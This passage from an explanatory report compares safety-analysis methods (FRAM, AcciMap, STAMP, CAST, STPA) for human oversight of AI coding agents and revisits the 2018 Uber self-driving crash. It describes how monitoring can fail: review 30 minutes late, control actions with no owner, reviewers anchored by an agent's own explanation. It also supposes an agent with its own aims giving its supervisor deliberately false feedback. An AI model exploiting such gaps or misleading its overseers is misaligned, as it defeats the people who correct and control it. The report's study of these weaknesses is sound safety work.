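FRAM's usual assumptions also need changing for an AI agent. Hollnagel advises analysts to assume that technology is stable unless they have reason not to, that people vary often and widely, and that organisations vary slowly but widely. A coding agent may write different commands for similar tasks, and its behaviour can change when the developer updates the model. An analyst who assumed the agent was stable might look for variation only in the supervisor's work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) avoids this by giving an AI coding agent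 its own function, in a study of how oversight could weaken inside an AI company even when it is well designed.

### Does FRAM leave out the regulator?

Stanton's main criticism of FRAM is that it leaves out government and regulators. A possible answer in Hollnagel's guide is that FRAM has no levels, so an analyst can describe the function "to set rules for agents' permissions" in the same way as "to approve a command". *FRAM-based causal analysis and barrier measures to mitigate dust explosions* similarly includes laws and regulations among the controls on a function.

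This shows that FRAM can include a regulator, but the method gives the analyst little reason to do so. Hollnagel's stopping rule separates foreground functions, which can vary in ways that affect the outcome, from background functions, which the analyst assumes stay constant during the event and does not trace further. A law would usually be the output of a background function. A law that nobody wrote is even harder to represent, because FRAM mainly describes what people do.

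Hollnagel also claims that FRAM, unlike most methods, has no built-in model of how accidents happen. This is doubtful, because an analyst who starts by assuming that failures come from the same adjustments as successes already has a view of how accidents happen, and will probably find plenty of adjustments.

FRAM also takes more effort. The three specialists in Stanton's comparison rated it as slow and hard to use, with a high need for training, and AcciMap as quick and easy. Wong and Pawlicki report, however, that hospital staff found AcciMap fairly intuitive but sometimes time-consuming.

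### The supervisor's position

FRAM is better than AcciMap for working out what the supervisor could see and how much time she had. It treats information as something her work needs, and an imprecise request as something that uses up her time. Hollnagel's suggested interview questions cover missing information, time pressure and short staffing. An AcciMap can include the prompt and the staffing cut, but the method gives the analyst little help in thinking of them. Analysts may also fall back on familiar labels, since HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap* gives "loss of situational awareness" as an example of an actor-level factor.

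AcciMap shows the supervisor's power more clearly than FRAM does. Its ActorMap would show that other people controlled the credential and the backup. An analyst using FRAM could reach the same conclusion by noticing that her approvals and refusals affect which commands run but not where the company stores its backup. However, none of FRAM's six aspects is specifically about authority.

AcciMap is also better than FRAM at identifying who set the conditions, because an empty level prompts the analyst to look for decisions by senior managers, suppliers and regulators. Hollnagel gives the right level of staffing as an example of what a background function in FRAM might provide. That is reasonable for a single afternoon, during which staffing does not change. But an analyst who studies only the day of the accident could then treat the missing reviewer as fixed and never ask who removed the post.

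Neither diagram necessarily records what those people knew. Rasmussen thought investigators should ask whether each decision-maker had accurate information about the state of the work, understood how their actions affected it and knew where the safety limits were. For the manager who cut the second post, investigators would need to find out whether anyone had measured how long a proper check took and whether the near-miss reports had arrived before the decision.

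## How do STAMP, CAST and STPA examine the oversight arrangement itself?

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) gives an investigator a more direct way to examine what the manager knew when cutting the second reviewer. Leveson, who proposed the model at MIT in the early 2000s, argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the most effective accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about every factor involved, including organisational ones.

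STAMP treats accidents as failures of control, so an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

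In STAMP, a safety constraint is a limit the system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers, which can be people, organisations or machines, enforce these constraints by issuing control actions to whatever is below them, and they receive feedback about the results. A controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is what it believes about the state of the thing it controls. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) explains that a process model can be wrong from the start, for example because of poor training, or become wrong because feedback is incorrect, missing or late.

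Most controllers are themselves controlled by someone else, so the loops form a hierarchical control structure that can extend from a machine operator to a legislature. Leveson and Thomas count equipment design, procedures, insurance, law and workplace culture as forms of control.

### The lost database as a set of control loops

An analyst could draw the invented company like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
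|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | The supervisor's work | Set staffing, workload and review policy | Number of requests cleared; near-miss reports, if they arrive |
| Infrastructure staff | The agent's permissions and the backup | Issue the credential; choose the backup's disk | Backup logs; near-miss reports, if they arrive |
| Supervisor | The agent | Approve or refuse a command | The text of each command |
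| Agent | The servers | Run approved commands | The servers' output |

In STAMP, the supervisor and the agent are both controllers, and both are controlled by someone else. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide, as with HFACS and AcciMap, whether the agent is a piece of equipment or a decision-maker. The analyst examines the agent's choice of command in the same way as the supervisor's approval or the managers' staffing decision.

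The table also shows a mismatch between the supervisor's responsibility and her authority. Leveson recommends checking each controller's responsibility, authority and accountability, where authority means the control actions available to the controller. The company made the supervisor responsible for preventing destructive commands, but her only control action was to approve or refuse them one at a time. Her feedback showed the commands the agent proposed, but not their effects or the location of the backup.

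### CAST and why the approval made sense

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) has five steps:

1. Collect the basic facts, including the events, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Examine each controller to find out why it did not prevent the loss.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or changes that weakened it over time.
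5. Recommend improvements and a way to check that they work.

In the third and most distinctive step, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, analysts identify each component's safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions that occurred, the context that explains them, and the flaws in the component's process model that contributed. Analysts assume that the action seemed reasonable at the time and try to find out why.

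Leveson's analysis of a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows how much this can change the result. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets inside. Gas built up. An automatic system closed the waste-gas exhaust to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The safety devices all worked as designed until the reactor and a connected vessel burst.

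The operators had increased the heat when it was already too high and had not responded to alarms. Leveson notes that most accident reports would label this a human failure and stop there. But nobody had trained the operators to start up the plant, and the control system did not show them how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming up too slowly and that alarms were normal during a restart. They also believed, as the designers did, that the liquid and the catalyst could not react. Tests had once supported that belief, but the catalyst's composition had changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The change had already led to similar incidents, though no explosions, at other Shell installations.

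The same analysis of the invented supervisor would start with the feedback she received. If one request in 10,000 would erase the database, as in the fault-tree example, she could approve everything for weeks without seeing any harm, and each quiet day would strengthen her belief that the agent's commands were safe. If she wrongly refused a command, a developer whose work had stopped would probably complain within minutes, whereas a mistaken approval would usually have no visible effect. She may also have believed that the backup would cover any mistake, which was a reasonable belief that nobody had corrected.

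Given that process model, approving a command that looked like the others was sensible. An investigator would still have to interview the supervisor to check these beliefs, because the supervisor may have approved the command despite having doubts.

The analyst should examine the managers' decision in the same way. If the only figure they received was the number of requests cleared each day, cutting a reviewer would have seemed harmless, because one person still cleared the queue. The near-miss reports could have corrected the managers' process model, so the analyst would need to trace where those reports went.

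The agent is harder to examine. Leveson notes that the process model of ordinary software may be stored in variables, which an engineer can look up. A language model has no variable labelled "location of the backup", so the analyst has to infer the agent's process model from the instructions and server output it had received and anything it wrote before requesting the deletion.

CAST also depends on access to the people involved. The official Moerdijk report did not explain the decision to configure the control system without help for operators during a restart, and Leveson could only guess why some management controls were inadequate. An analyst working from published documents may therefore explain the operators' behaviour much better than the managers', which makes the managers look careless.

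CAST also does not divide up fault, so a CAST report would not give a court the percentage of the loss to charge to the company. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what groups of AI agents have done, treats learning from an accident and establishing liability as two separate uses of the same evidence.

### STPA and the hazard that was already there

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same model before an accident. Its four steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could cause them or lead to a loss in some other way.

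Defining the purpose means listing losses, hazards and constraints. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as the permanent loss of customer data. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the invented company, one hazard might be that a single command can destroy customer data beyond recovery. The constraint reverses the hazard by requiring that no single command be able to do that.

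Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to name individual components or causes at this stage, and give "operator is distracted" as an example of a mistake. The rule keeps analysts from starting with the supervisor's carelessness. It also lets them see the danger much earlier, because the company was in the hazardous state from the day it combined the broad credential with a backup on the same disk, even while nothing was going wrong.

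An action is unsafe only in a particular context, so the analyst has to specify when approving a command would be dangerous. STPA has four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Not providing the action | She does not approve a command to copy the database to another disk before risky maintenance |
| Providing the action | She approves a command that erases the database while the only backup is on the same disk |
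| Providing it too early, too late or out of order | She approves the removal of an old copy before the agent has finished making the new one |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | She gives a standing approval for clean-up commands on a test server and leaves it in force when the agent moves to the customer database |

The second example describes what happened. The first shows that it would also be unsafe for the supervisor to refuse everything. The fourth applies only if the company adds a standing approval, because a single click has no duration.

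To find the scenarios, the analyst works round the control loop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a version with four starting points, which for the supervisor might give:

- She has accurate information about the command but misjudges it, perhaps because she is in a hurry.
- She makes a reasonable decision on information that is wrong, late or missing.
- She refuses the command, but a software fault prevents the refusal from taking effect.
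- She approves a command that is normally harmless, but the server responds in a way nobody expected.

Retraining her might help with the first. The others need changes to the prompt, the software or the servers. An analyst can also write constraints for the people above her. If a thorough check takes three minutes, one reviewer can complete 160 in an eight-hour day, so managers must not send her more than that. Her 200 requests a day would have broken this constraint.

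*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) calls CAST the "sister-process" of STPA and points out that a company with a finished STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly after an accident, because the control structure and the list of unsafe actions would already exist. Investigators who reuse this work could also repeat its mistakes. For example, if the STPA diagram left out the backup, they might leave it out too.

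### An AI company's oversight, from public documents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), is among the most detailed attempts to apply these ideas to AI agents. The researchers analysed a coding agent working inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from legislation and developers' published safety frameworks and reports. They used STPA, FRAM and STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which looks for gaps in a description of how a system should operate.

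The STECA control structure had 21 rows, each with places for a controller, a control action, a process and a feedback channel. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Public documents described monitoring and code review in some detail, but four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the agent can reach
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use of the model and producing quarterly summaries
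- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of the model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

In one row, which closely resembles the invented supervisor's job, staff see each command that is not on a preapproved list, with some context, and must approve it. The documents do not identify who writes or updates the list. Code reviewers check individual changes, so the permissions could gradually become too broad without any single change looking wrong.

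Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer could widen deployment by allowing temporary use of a model before a full audit, while nobody had a matching power to narrow it. But another row of their table gives the same officer power to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope when deciding how far to scale up a model. The table better supports a narrower claim, that no named person has the job of pulling back a model already in use.

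Delay was another problem. Where the documents gave a figure, a person reviewed a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ended. An agent running one command every ten seconds could run 180 more in that time. Some sessions last for hours, so the first dangerous command might be much more than 30 minutes old when someone reviewed it. At the invented company's slower pace, the supervisor would have handled about 12 more requests before a warning arrived. The warning could not have saved the database, because the deletion was immediate and permanent.

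The STPA produced a similar result from a simpler structure, in which safety staff and a software engineer control the agent and the agent changes the company's code. In one unsafe control action, safety staff shut down the agent only after it had produced harmful output. This delay could occur because the warning reached them late, or because they recognised the danger at once but had to wait for the company's decision procedure.

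With FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues looked for ways in which controls that work as designed could weaken through ordinary use, and described four patterns:

- Permissions, monitoring rules and review standards all loosen under the same pressure for speed, so the safeguards weaken together.
- The company upgrades the model overnight, but its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard against which reviewers judge its new work.
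- Reviewers read the agent's explanation with its code and check whether the two agree, when they should be judging the code independently.

The last pattern does not depend on time pressure. The explanation can anchor even a careful reviewer, so giving the invented supervisor more time per request would not necessarily prevent it.

These findings are based on public documents, so an owner the company has not disclosed looks the same as one who does not exist. Carlucci and colleagues say that only a developer could confirm whether the patterns occur in practice. They lacked the data to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, and they acknowledge that other analysts could plausibly draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards.

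A 2025 STPA of health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found similar weaknesses, including delayed or unused feedback and clinical rules without a clear owner. (PSAS, MIT's research group on these methods, lists the study among its publications.) These problems may be common in large organisations, but the method could also explain part of the resemblance, because an analyst who fills in a table with columns for owners and feedback is likely to find empty cells.

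### From hazards to rules for an agent's tools

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose preventing harm by turning the hazards an analyst finds into rules on how an agent uses its tools. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. When a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague involved, revealing the reason for the appointment.

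The researchers adapted the first part of STPA. They listed the people affected, what each valued and how the agent's behaviour could damage it, then wrote requirements to prevent the most important losses. One requirement was that emails must not include private information unless the user authorises it. They then turned this into a rule that software can check: an email must not contain data that is private to anyone other than its recipient.

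The rules can block an action, require one, allow it without confirmation or send it to the user for a decision. A separate program would enforce them before each tool runs, so safety would not depend on the agent following them. In the lost-database case, the company could block deleting the database unless a recent backup existed on another disk, allow routine commands without confirmation, and send the supervisor only the doubtful ones. If 180 of her 200 daily requests were routine, she would have 24 minutes for each of the other 20.

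Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent, not a working product. The checking software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none within the limits of the search once the rules were added. Safe sequences were still possible under the rules. The guarantee holds only if the privacy labels on the data are correct. The researchers also concentrate on agents with narrow tasks, because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose agent. A coding agent that can run any server command is closer to the difficult case, but a company could probably still write a rule for the few actions it can never undo.

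### Effort, hierarchy and agents that change

*A hybrid STAMP-fuzzy DEMATEL-ISM approach*, a study of building collapses in China, describes STAMP analysis as time-consuming and dependent on highly expert analysts. It adds that the lack of a standard set of causes makes it hard to compile statistics from many accidents. In STPA, according to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), analysts work from a diagram of a generic control loop marked with suggested causal factors. These factors are prompts for the analyst and, unlike HFACS categories, can't be counted across a large set of accidents.

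The STPA in Carlucci and colleagues' AI study had only seven control actions but produced roughly 250 loss scenarios. They used a language model to generate the scenarios. The full list was too detailed to be useful, so they used another instance of the model to group the scenarios into about 30 general ones.

Leveson replies with a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where one team used STPA and another used HAZOP. HAZOP is a long-established method in which specialists consider deviations such as "no flow" in each part of a process. Neither team knew that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a problem with a gas supply valve that contributed to the fire. Only the STPA team anticipated the causes, with less than half the people and time.

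This is encouraging, but it comes from a single plant, and the STPA specialists had more than ten years' experience. John Thomas, who co-wrote the study, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. They claim in the handbook that STPA found everything the older methods did, and more, in every comparison. In 2026 Leveson wrote more cautiously that there had been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that the published ones had methodological weaknesses. The study tested hazard prediction, so it does not show that CAST investigations are quick.

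Another objection is that a hierarchy misrepresents relationships in which nobody is clearly in charge. The supervisor in the invented example formally controlled the agent, but its 200 requests a day set the pace of her work. If an outside firm had supplied the agent, that firm would have decided what the approval prompt showed, and the company would have decided whether to buy the agent. An analyst could place the supplier above the company, below it or beside it, and readers might judge the supplier's responsibility differently in each case.

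STAMP can represent some of this, since the same component can be both a controller and a controlled process, and several controllers can act on one thing. The system's boundary may be a bigger problem. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. This suits someone trying to improve a system, but a company that follows the advice might leave out its supplier. The analyst can choose a wider boundary. A CAST study of the Sikorsky S-92A helicopter, also on the MIT group's list, examined a hypothetical accident based on a real incident and found unsafe decisions by the flight crew, the operator, the manufacturer and the US aviation regulator.

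Leveson and Thomas say that STAMP leaves out no causes. Because it defines control broadly enough to include culture, law and insurance, almost any fact about an organisation can count as a weak control. The model therefore gives an analyst little help in deciding which weak controls mattered, and it is hard to see what evidence could show it to be wrong.

The most serious doubts concern whether these methods suit AI. Leveson argues that ordinary software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended but the intention was unsafe. The Mars lander fits this description, but an AI agent that erases a database does not, because its behaviour comes from training on examples and no developer wrote a rule telling it to do so. Kroll and colleagues therefore leave open whether STAMP's usefulness extends to AI, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that STPA needs adapting, partly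 because an AI system's capabilities can be probabilistic. Carlucci and colleagues were able to apply STPA without changing its standard procedure, which shows that an analyst can complete the steps but not that the resulting list of hazards is close to complete.

An agent that changes after the analysis is a more familiar problem. Leveson argues that accidents usually follow a change that undermines an assumption behind the original design, as when Shell's catalyst changed and nobody retested it. An STPA should record such assumptions, and a company could repeat the relevant parts of the analysis whenever it installs a new model. If the agent keeps learning while it works, there may be no obvious time to repeat them.

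An agent with aims of its own would further weaken the control loop, because the supervisor's process model would depend on information from a source with a reason to mislead her. Leveson says that STPA covers intentional causes as well as accidental ones, so an analyst can include a scenario in which feedback is deliberately false. FRAM is less suited to such scenarios because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) leaves open whether categories drawn from STPA could cover every way of losing control of very advanced AI. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to mistake passing it for being safe.

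### What the analyst learns about the supervisor

CAST is more useful than HFACS or AcciMap for judging whether the supervisor could see the danger, because the analyst has to set out what feedback the supervisor received and what she believed as a result. None of FRAM's six aspects covers her beliefs. An analyst using CAST could find that the prompt was accurate but the supervisor made a wrong assumption about the backup. A clearer description of the command might not have corrected that assumption.

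STPA accounts for time through actions that are too late and feedback that arrives after the decision. These categories fit a delayed warning better than a heavy workload. Each of the supervisor's approvals could be on time even though the day's total workload was impossible, so the analyst has to look one level up, at the managers who set the number of requests. FRAM shows more clearly how that number gradually rose over seven months.

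The reviewer's power is easiest to establish with a control structure, because it lists each controller's actions next to its responsibilities. But the diagram can exaggerate that power if the analyst lists "refuse" as an available action without finding out what happened to reviewers who refused often.

The analyst must examine, in the same way, the feedback and process models of the people who set her working conditions, including managers, infrastructure staff and, if the analyst includes them, suppliers and regulators. Whether this explains anything depends on how far the analyst goes, since "managers did not provide adequate feedback" explains no more than "she should have checked". To explain the staffing cut, an investigator would have to find out what the managers thought the second reviewer was for, and whether anyone had told them how many dangerous commands the two reviewers had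 been catching.

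## What happens when one crash is analysed eight ways?

Uber made a similar staffing cut about five months before one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when the car hit her at 39 mph. Behind the wheel was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and the car's behaviour and take control if a collision was about to happen.

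Stanton used this crash to compare eight analysis methods, relying on a short preliminary report and news coverage. The NTSB published the fullest account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), several months later. It corrects some of the details the eight analyses relied on and adds others that matter for judging the supervisor's job.

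### What the car detected

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its label for her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

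| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other"; the software places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
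| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again; the software recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez steers left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber delayed braking deliberately, to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. The car gave no warning when this second began. Once it ended, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

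Fortune (2019) reported in March of that year that the car's automated braking had been disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". This description combines two decisions that the final report treats separately. Uber's own software could brake quite hard, but only under the conditions above. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was a separate system that switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems could not safely operate at the same time, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

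Volvo's braking system might have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement, and the system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

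### One person in place of two

When Vasquez began training in 2017, each test car carried two people, one ready to take over and the other recording anything unusual on a laptop. Uber merged the jobs that autumn, after fitting a tablet that made recording easier, and the change let it run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified the recording. But one person now had to do both jobs, and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The driver also no longer had a colleague to help watch the road, whose presence had reminded her of her responsibilities.

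A camera in each car recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a driver. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed her recordings. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had won a performance award, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

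On the night of the crash, Vasquez's account streamed a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

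A driver watching the road would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so the test is better evidence about the lighting than about how quickly a driver would have reacted.

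The division of work between driver and software could have delayed even an attentive driver's response. Uber expected safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but the report does not describe any display of what the software had detected. A driver who saw Herzberg would therefore have had to judge whether the car was about to brake. The software suppressed its braking partly to give the driver a chance to act, and the driver could have spent that time waiting for the car to brake.

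### What the NTSB put first

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment", which it attributes to distraction by her phone. It then lists three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The NTSB traces all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The last factors listed are Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

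The but-for test does not produce this order. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash, but the Volvo's own braking might have too. In a simulation Uber ran, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and braked in time. Putting Vasquez first fits Rasmussen's observation that analysts typically settle on an error by somebody directly involved in the events.

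The rest of the report focuses less on the safety driver. Only two of its 19 findings are mainly about her conduct during the drive. It makes six recommendations, two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. These mostly concern how companies and governments should control testing, though someone who read only the probable-cause statement could easily conclude that the main lesson was about phones.

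Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, added a statement that attributed complacency to Uber's managers as well as to Vasquez. He said the managers decided they no longer needed a second person because the tests were going so well and recording had become easier.

By law, the agency investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. Criminal responsibility was a separate matter for prosecutors.

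### The driver's conviction

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked another Arizona county to decide on charges. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The office did not explain why (Jones Day, 2019). The letter also referred Vasquez to the police for further investigation, according to *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019).

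Prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Vasquez faced criminal punishment and Uber did not, which makes the case look like a moral crumple zone. But Vasquez had real control over the outcome, because she had a clear view of the road, a few seconds to act and working brakes. In those respects she was better placed than the invented supervisor. Without the Yavapai office's reasons, we cannot tell whether it thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that the evidence did not fit a criminal offence.

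### Eight accounts of the same driver

Five of the methods that Stanton applied to the crash are AcciMap, fault trees, FRAM, HFACS and STAMP with CAST. The other three work as follows:

- A Bow-Tie diagram puts a hazardous event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst places defences along the lines between them.
- STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) gives each person or object a row on a timeline and records what each did.
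- EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) maps a system as three networks, which cover tasks, information, and the people and equipment that communicate. After an accident, the analyst marks the parts that performed badly.

Stanton's accounts of Vasquez and her job differ considerably:

| Method | What it recorded about Vasquez | What it recorded about her job |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | She started the show, glanced at the road intermittently and steered too late | Nothing beyond the sequence of acts |
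| Bow-Tie | The show distracted her and she watched the road only intermittently | Uber's training and procedures, as a defence that failed |
| Fault tree | She intervened too late | Eight-hour shifts, working alone, complacency, a display to monitor and no warning |
| EAST | She did not monitor the road or the car adequately, or take over in time | The car did not monitor her alertness or warn her |
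| FRAM | She did not monitor the road adequately or take control in time | The car did not warn her |
| HFACS | She lost awareness of the road and committed a routine violation by watching the show | "Overtasking of driver", conflicting tasks and a failure to identify risky behaviour |
| STAMP-CAST | She did not brake | Poor training and procedures on phones, no warning, and no standards or regulations for testing |
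| AcciMap | She watched the show and intervened too late | Eight-hour shifts with one driver, a display to monitor, no alert, and missing standards |

Stanton describes fault trees, Bow-Tie and STEP as linear methods that tend to look for faulty components and emphasise human error. The STEP analysis fits that description. It would help an investigator establish the sequence of events, but it does not explain Vasquez's behaviour.

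The fault tree does not fit nearly as well, because it also includes possible reasons she was watching the show: long shifts of repetitive work, being alone in the car, and too much confidence in the automation. Stanton's FRAM analysis mainly shows that seven of 13 functions, including monitoring the road, did not perform as expected. The fault tree, though supposedly linear, explains more about why she stopped watching the road.

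The HFACS analysis also records more about workload than the STAMP-CAST analysis. It lists the driver's many duties, including watching the road, the instruments, the car's behaviour and the tablet. The STAMP-CAST analysis covers much higher levels of the system, including Volvo, regulators and international standards, but includes little about the driver's workload. It also omits what Vasquez believed about the car, which a CAST analyst is supposed to examine.

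These differences arise partly because the analyst developed some of the analyses further than others. The seven analyses other than AcciMap each consist of a diagram or table and a short explanation. A longer CAST analysis would probably have examined Vasquez's beliefs, and a longer FRAM analysis could have traced how the job changed when Uber removed the second person. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what each method can find at its best, though it is better evidence that the label "linear" or "systemic" does not determine what an analyst will find.

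A diagram can also look more precise than the reasoning behind it. Stanton built the fault tree entirely from AND gates because the crash had already happened. Read literally, the tree makes all ten basic events necessary, which implies that a shorter shift would have prevented Herzberg's death. That is hard to believe, because Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes before the crash and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Months of long, monotonous shifts may have encouraged a habit of watching shows, but gates represent that sort of influence poorly.

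### Remedies from the AcciMap

The AcciMap was the broadest of the eight analyses. A later paper on the same work, by Stanton and three colleagues, counts 19 people, organisations and objects on its ActorMap and 39 decisions, actions and events on the AcciMap itself. These range from the phone to the competition between companies to release the first fully autonomous car. Stanton added two levels to Rasmussen's usual six and proposed remedies at all eight:

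| Level | Example of a remedy |
|---|---|
| International influences | Set standards for road testing, such as two testers in each car |
| National committees | Set national standards for testing |
| Federal and state government | Require permits for tests on public roads |
| Regulators and associations | Enforce the permits |
| Company management and local government | Analyse the driver's workload; improve the street lighting |
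| Technical and operational management | Leave the Volvo's safety systems on; share tasks between two drivers |
| Driving | Keep one driver's eyes on the road at all times |
| Equipment and environment | Put phones in the glovebox before the car moves |

Ten of the 21 remedies are for different organisations to write or enforce rules for automated cars. The more specific remedies compare well with the changes Uber made when it resumed testing in December 2018. Uber put two people in each car and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and alerts a supervisor. Stanton's list has nothing equivalent, even though the EAST analysis had noted that the car did not monitor the driver's alertness.

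### What the early evidence left out

Stanton acknowledged that new facts might emerge but thought they were unlikely to change the comparison. That is reasonable for comparing how many levels each method covers, but less so for learning about the supervisor's job, because the most important facts about that job emerged later.

None of the eight analyses mentions that Uber had removed a second person from the car, that supervisors rarely checked the driver-facing recordings, or that Uber had caught 18 other drivers using phones. Several analyses treat the road or crossing area as unlit, but the NTSB reported that five of the six nearby streetlights were working and lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. The analyses say the car's software determined that emergency braking was needed, but Uber's engineers had disabled it. They could not include the one-second delay in Uber's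 software, which the NTSB revealed only in its final report.

The new facts would change some of the entries. Calling the phone use a routine violation implies that managers tolerated it, and in early 2019 there was little evidence that Uber's did. The final report provides some evidence. Uber's rules called for dismissal, but half of the drivers the company caught kept their jobs. An analyst could now also be much more confident in recording a failure to correct a known problem.

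The STAMP-CAST analysis would need a larger correction. Stanton concluded from it that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback, but two of them were failures of feedback: the car did not alert the driver when it detected an emergency and delayed braking, and managers did not regularly learn what the camera in each car recorded.

### How much weight can the ratings bear?

After the eight analyses, three specialists rated the methods, and AcciMap came out best overall. Some of the results were:

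| Method | System levels covered, out of 6 | Accident principles covered, out of 7 | Ease of use | Evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | High | Medium |
| STAMP-CAST | 6 | 5 | Low | Not rated |
| EAST | 5 | 5 | Medium | Not rated |
| Fault tree | 4 | 5 | Medium | High |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | High | Medium |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | High | Not rated |
| FRAM | 4 | 3 | Low | Not rated |
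| Bow-Tie | 3 | 4 | Medium | Not rated |

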